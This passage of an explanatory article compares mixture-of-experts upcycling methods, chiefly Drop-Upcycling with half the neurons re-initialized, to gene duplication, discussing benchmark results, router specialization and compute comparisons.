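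The re-initialization resembles degenerative mutation in that each copy loses a different half of the original. On average, a neuron survives in four of the eight experts. The chance that it disappears from all eight is (½)⁸, or about 0.4 percent, so an MLP with 7,168 neurons would lose only about 28 of them altogether.

But each token passes through only two experts. A quarter of the original neurons remain in both, half in one and a quarter in neither, so the change is not neutral when it happens. Nothing like purifying selection filters out harmful re-initializations, so training has to repair whatever damage they cause.

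A null mutation usually leaves a dead element, while re-initialization leaves a neuron with random weights, which training can put to a new use. Drop-Upcycling therefore removes old functions and also supplies neurons that can learn new ones.

Nakamura and colleagues compared several ways of initializing the experts. The table shows the average score on 12 Japanese and English tasks after training on 500 billion tokens. The column headings list the number of experts and the size of the dense model, in weights. The dense models scored 13.3 and 32.5.

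| How the experts start | 8 × 152 million | 8 × 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model random | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies first trained on different kinds of text | 18.5 | 38.6 |
| Copies with noise added to half the weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| All expert neurons random, rest of the model copied | 18.9 | 38.9 |
| Copies with half the neurons re-initialized | 19.7 | 40.3 |

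Experts that started as exact copies did worse than experts with entirely random weights, as long as the rest of the model came from the dense model. Over this much training, the knowledge in the copied MLPs helped less than the ability to develop independently. Re-initializing half of the neurons kept some of the copied knowledge and some of that independence.

Noise alone recovered more than half of the advantage in the larger model. This differs from what Komatsuzaki and colleagues found, though they used different models, more experts and shorter training. The table gives one score per model with no measure of variation between runs, so small differences mean little. However, exact copies and half-re-initialized copies rank in the same order at both model sizes.

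A re-initialization ratio of 50 percent also worked best among models trained with ratios from 0 to 100 percent, on up to 150 billion tokens each. Ratios of 10 and 25 percent did well early in training and then fell behind. Without re-initialization, the models improved little on the dense original.

Training the experts on different data before combining them was less effective. This method used 300 billion extra training tokens and led exact copies early on, but the two later improved at a similar rate. *Sparse Upcycling: Inference Inefficient Finetuning* (2024) reports that Wei and colleagues also found that the advantage of data-specific experts over plain copies shrinks as training continues.

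The largest Drop-Upcycling model used eight copies of the MLPs from a dense model with 3.7 billion weights. It scored 44.4, almost the same as the 44.5 scored by a dense model with 13 billion weights. Nakamura and colleagues report that it needed about a quarter of the training computation. That excludes the computation used to train the dense model that supplied the copies, and including it raises the figure to about 63 percent.

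### What the router shows about specialization

To see whether the experts had specialized, Nakamura and colleagues gave the models built from 1.5-billion-weight bases text from five sources: Japanese and English Wikipedia, Japanese and English web pages, and program code. They recorded how often the router sent tokens from each source to each expert.

In the model built from exact copies, two experts received nearly all the tokens and the others did little or nothing when the training penalty for uneven use of experts applied to the model as a whole. When the penalty applied to each layer separately, the router spread the tokens almost evenly, except in the last layer, and largely regardless of their source. With half of the neurons re-initialized, certain experts received mostly Japanese, English or code under either form of the penalty, as in models trained from random weights.

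For the exact copies, both forms of the penalty gave similar losses and task scores over 40 billion tokens. The model that concentrated on two experts did about as well as the one that used all eight, which suggests that the experts were still largely interchangeable. The first model's unused experts resemble silenced gene copies, except that the network still stores them.

Routing is indirect evidence of specialization because it shows which tokens each expert receives, not what the expert does with them. Two experts could receive different languages and still perform nearly the same computation. A stronger test would send Japanese tokens to an expert that normally receives code and measure how much the loss rises. A large rise would show that the model needs each expert for its own kind of text.

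### Neutral divergence or lower loss

Comparing the mixture of experts with the dense model tests whether the experts gained anything by diverging, because a mixture of identical experts would compute the same function as the dense model. If continued training made the dense model perform as well as the mixture, the divergence would be neutral.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues came close to this comparison with an image model. They had one expert process each token on average, so each training step took about as much computation as it did for the dense model. After seven more passes through the data, the upcycled model chose a correct label for 51.9 percent of held-out images, compared with 49.6 percent for the dense one. The difference was smaller on the ImageNet test, where the upcycled model scored 74.0 percent and the dense model 73.6 percent.

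The comparison for Drop-Upcycling is less direct, because two experts process each token and the experts no longer start as exact copies. The dense model with 3.7 billion weights scored 41.1 after its training was continued to 2.07 trillion tokens, while the model with re-initialized experts scored 44.4. The expert model used about 16 percent less computation, even counting the training of the original dense model.

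In both cases, separate experts did better than a single shared MLP, so the copies gained something by diverging. This makes them poor examples of strict subfunctionalization. Chance still determines which copy goes which way, through the random router, the added noise or the choice of neurons to re-initialize. Differences that don't affect the loss may persist for a while, but the loss seems to drive the lasting divergence in these models.
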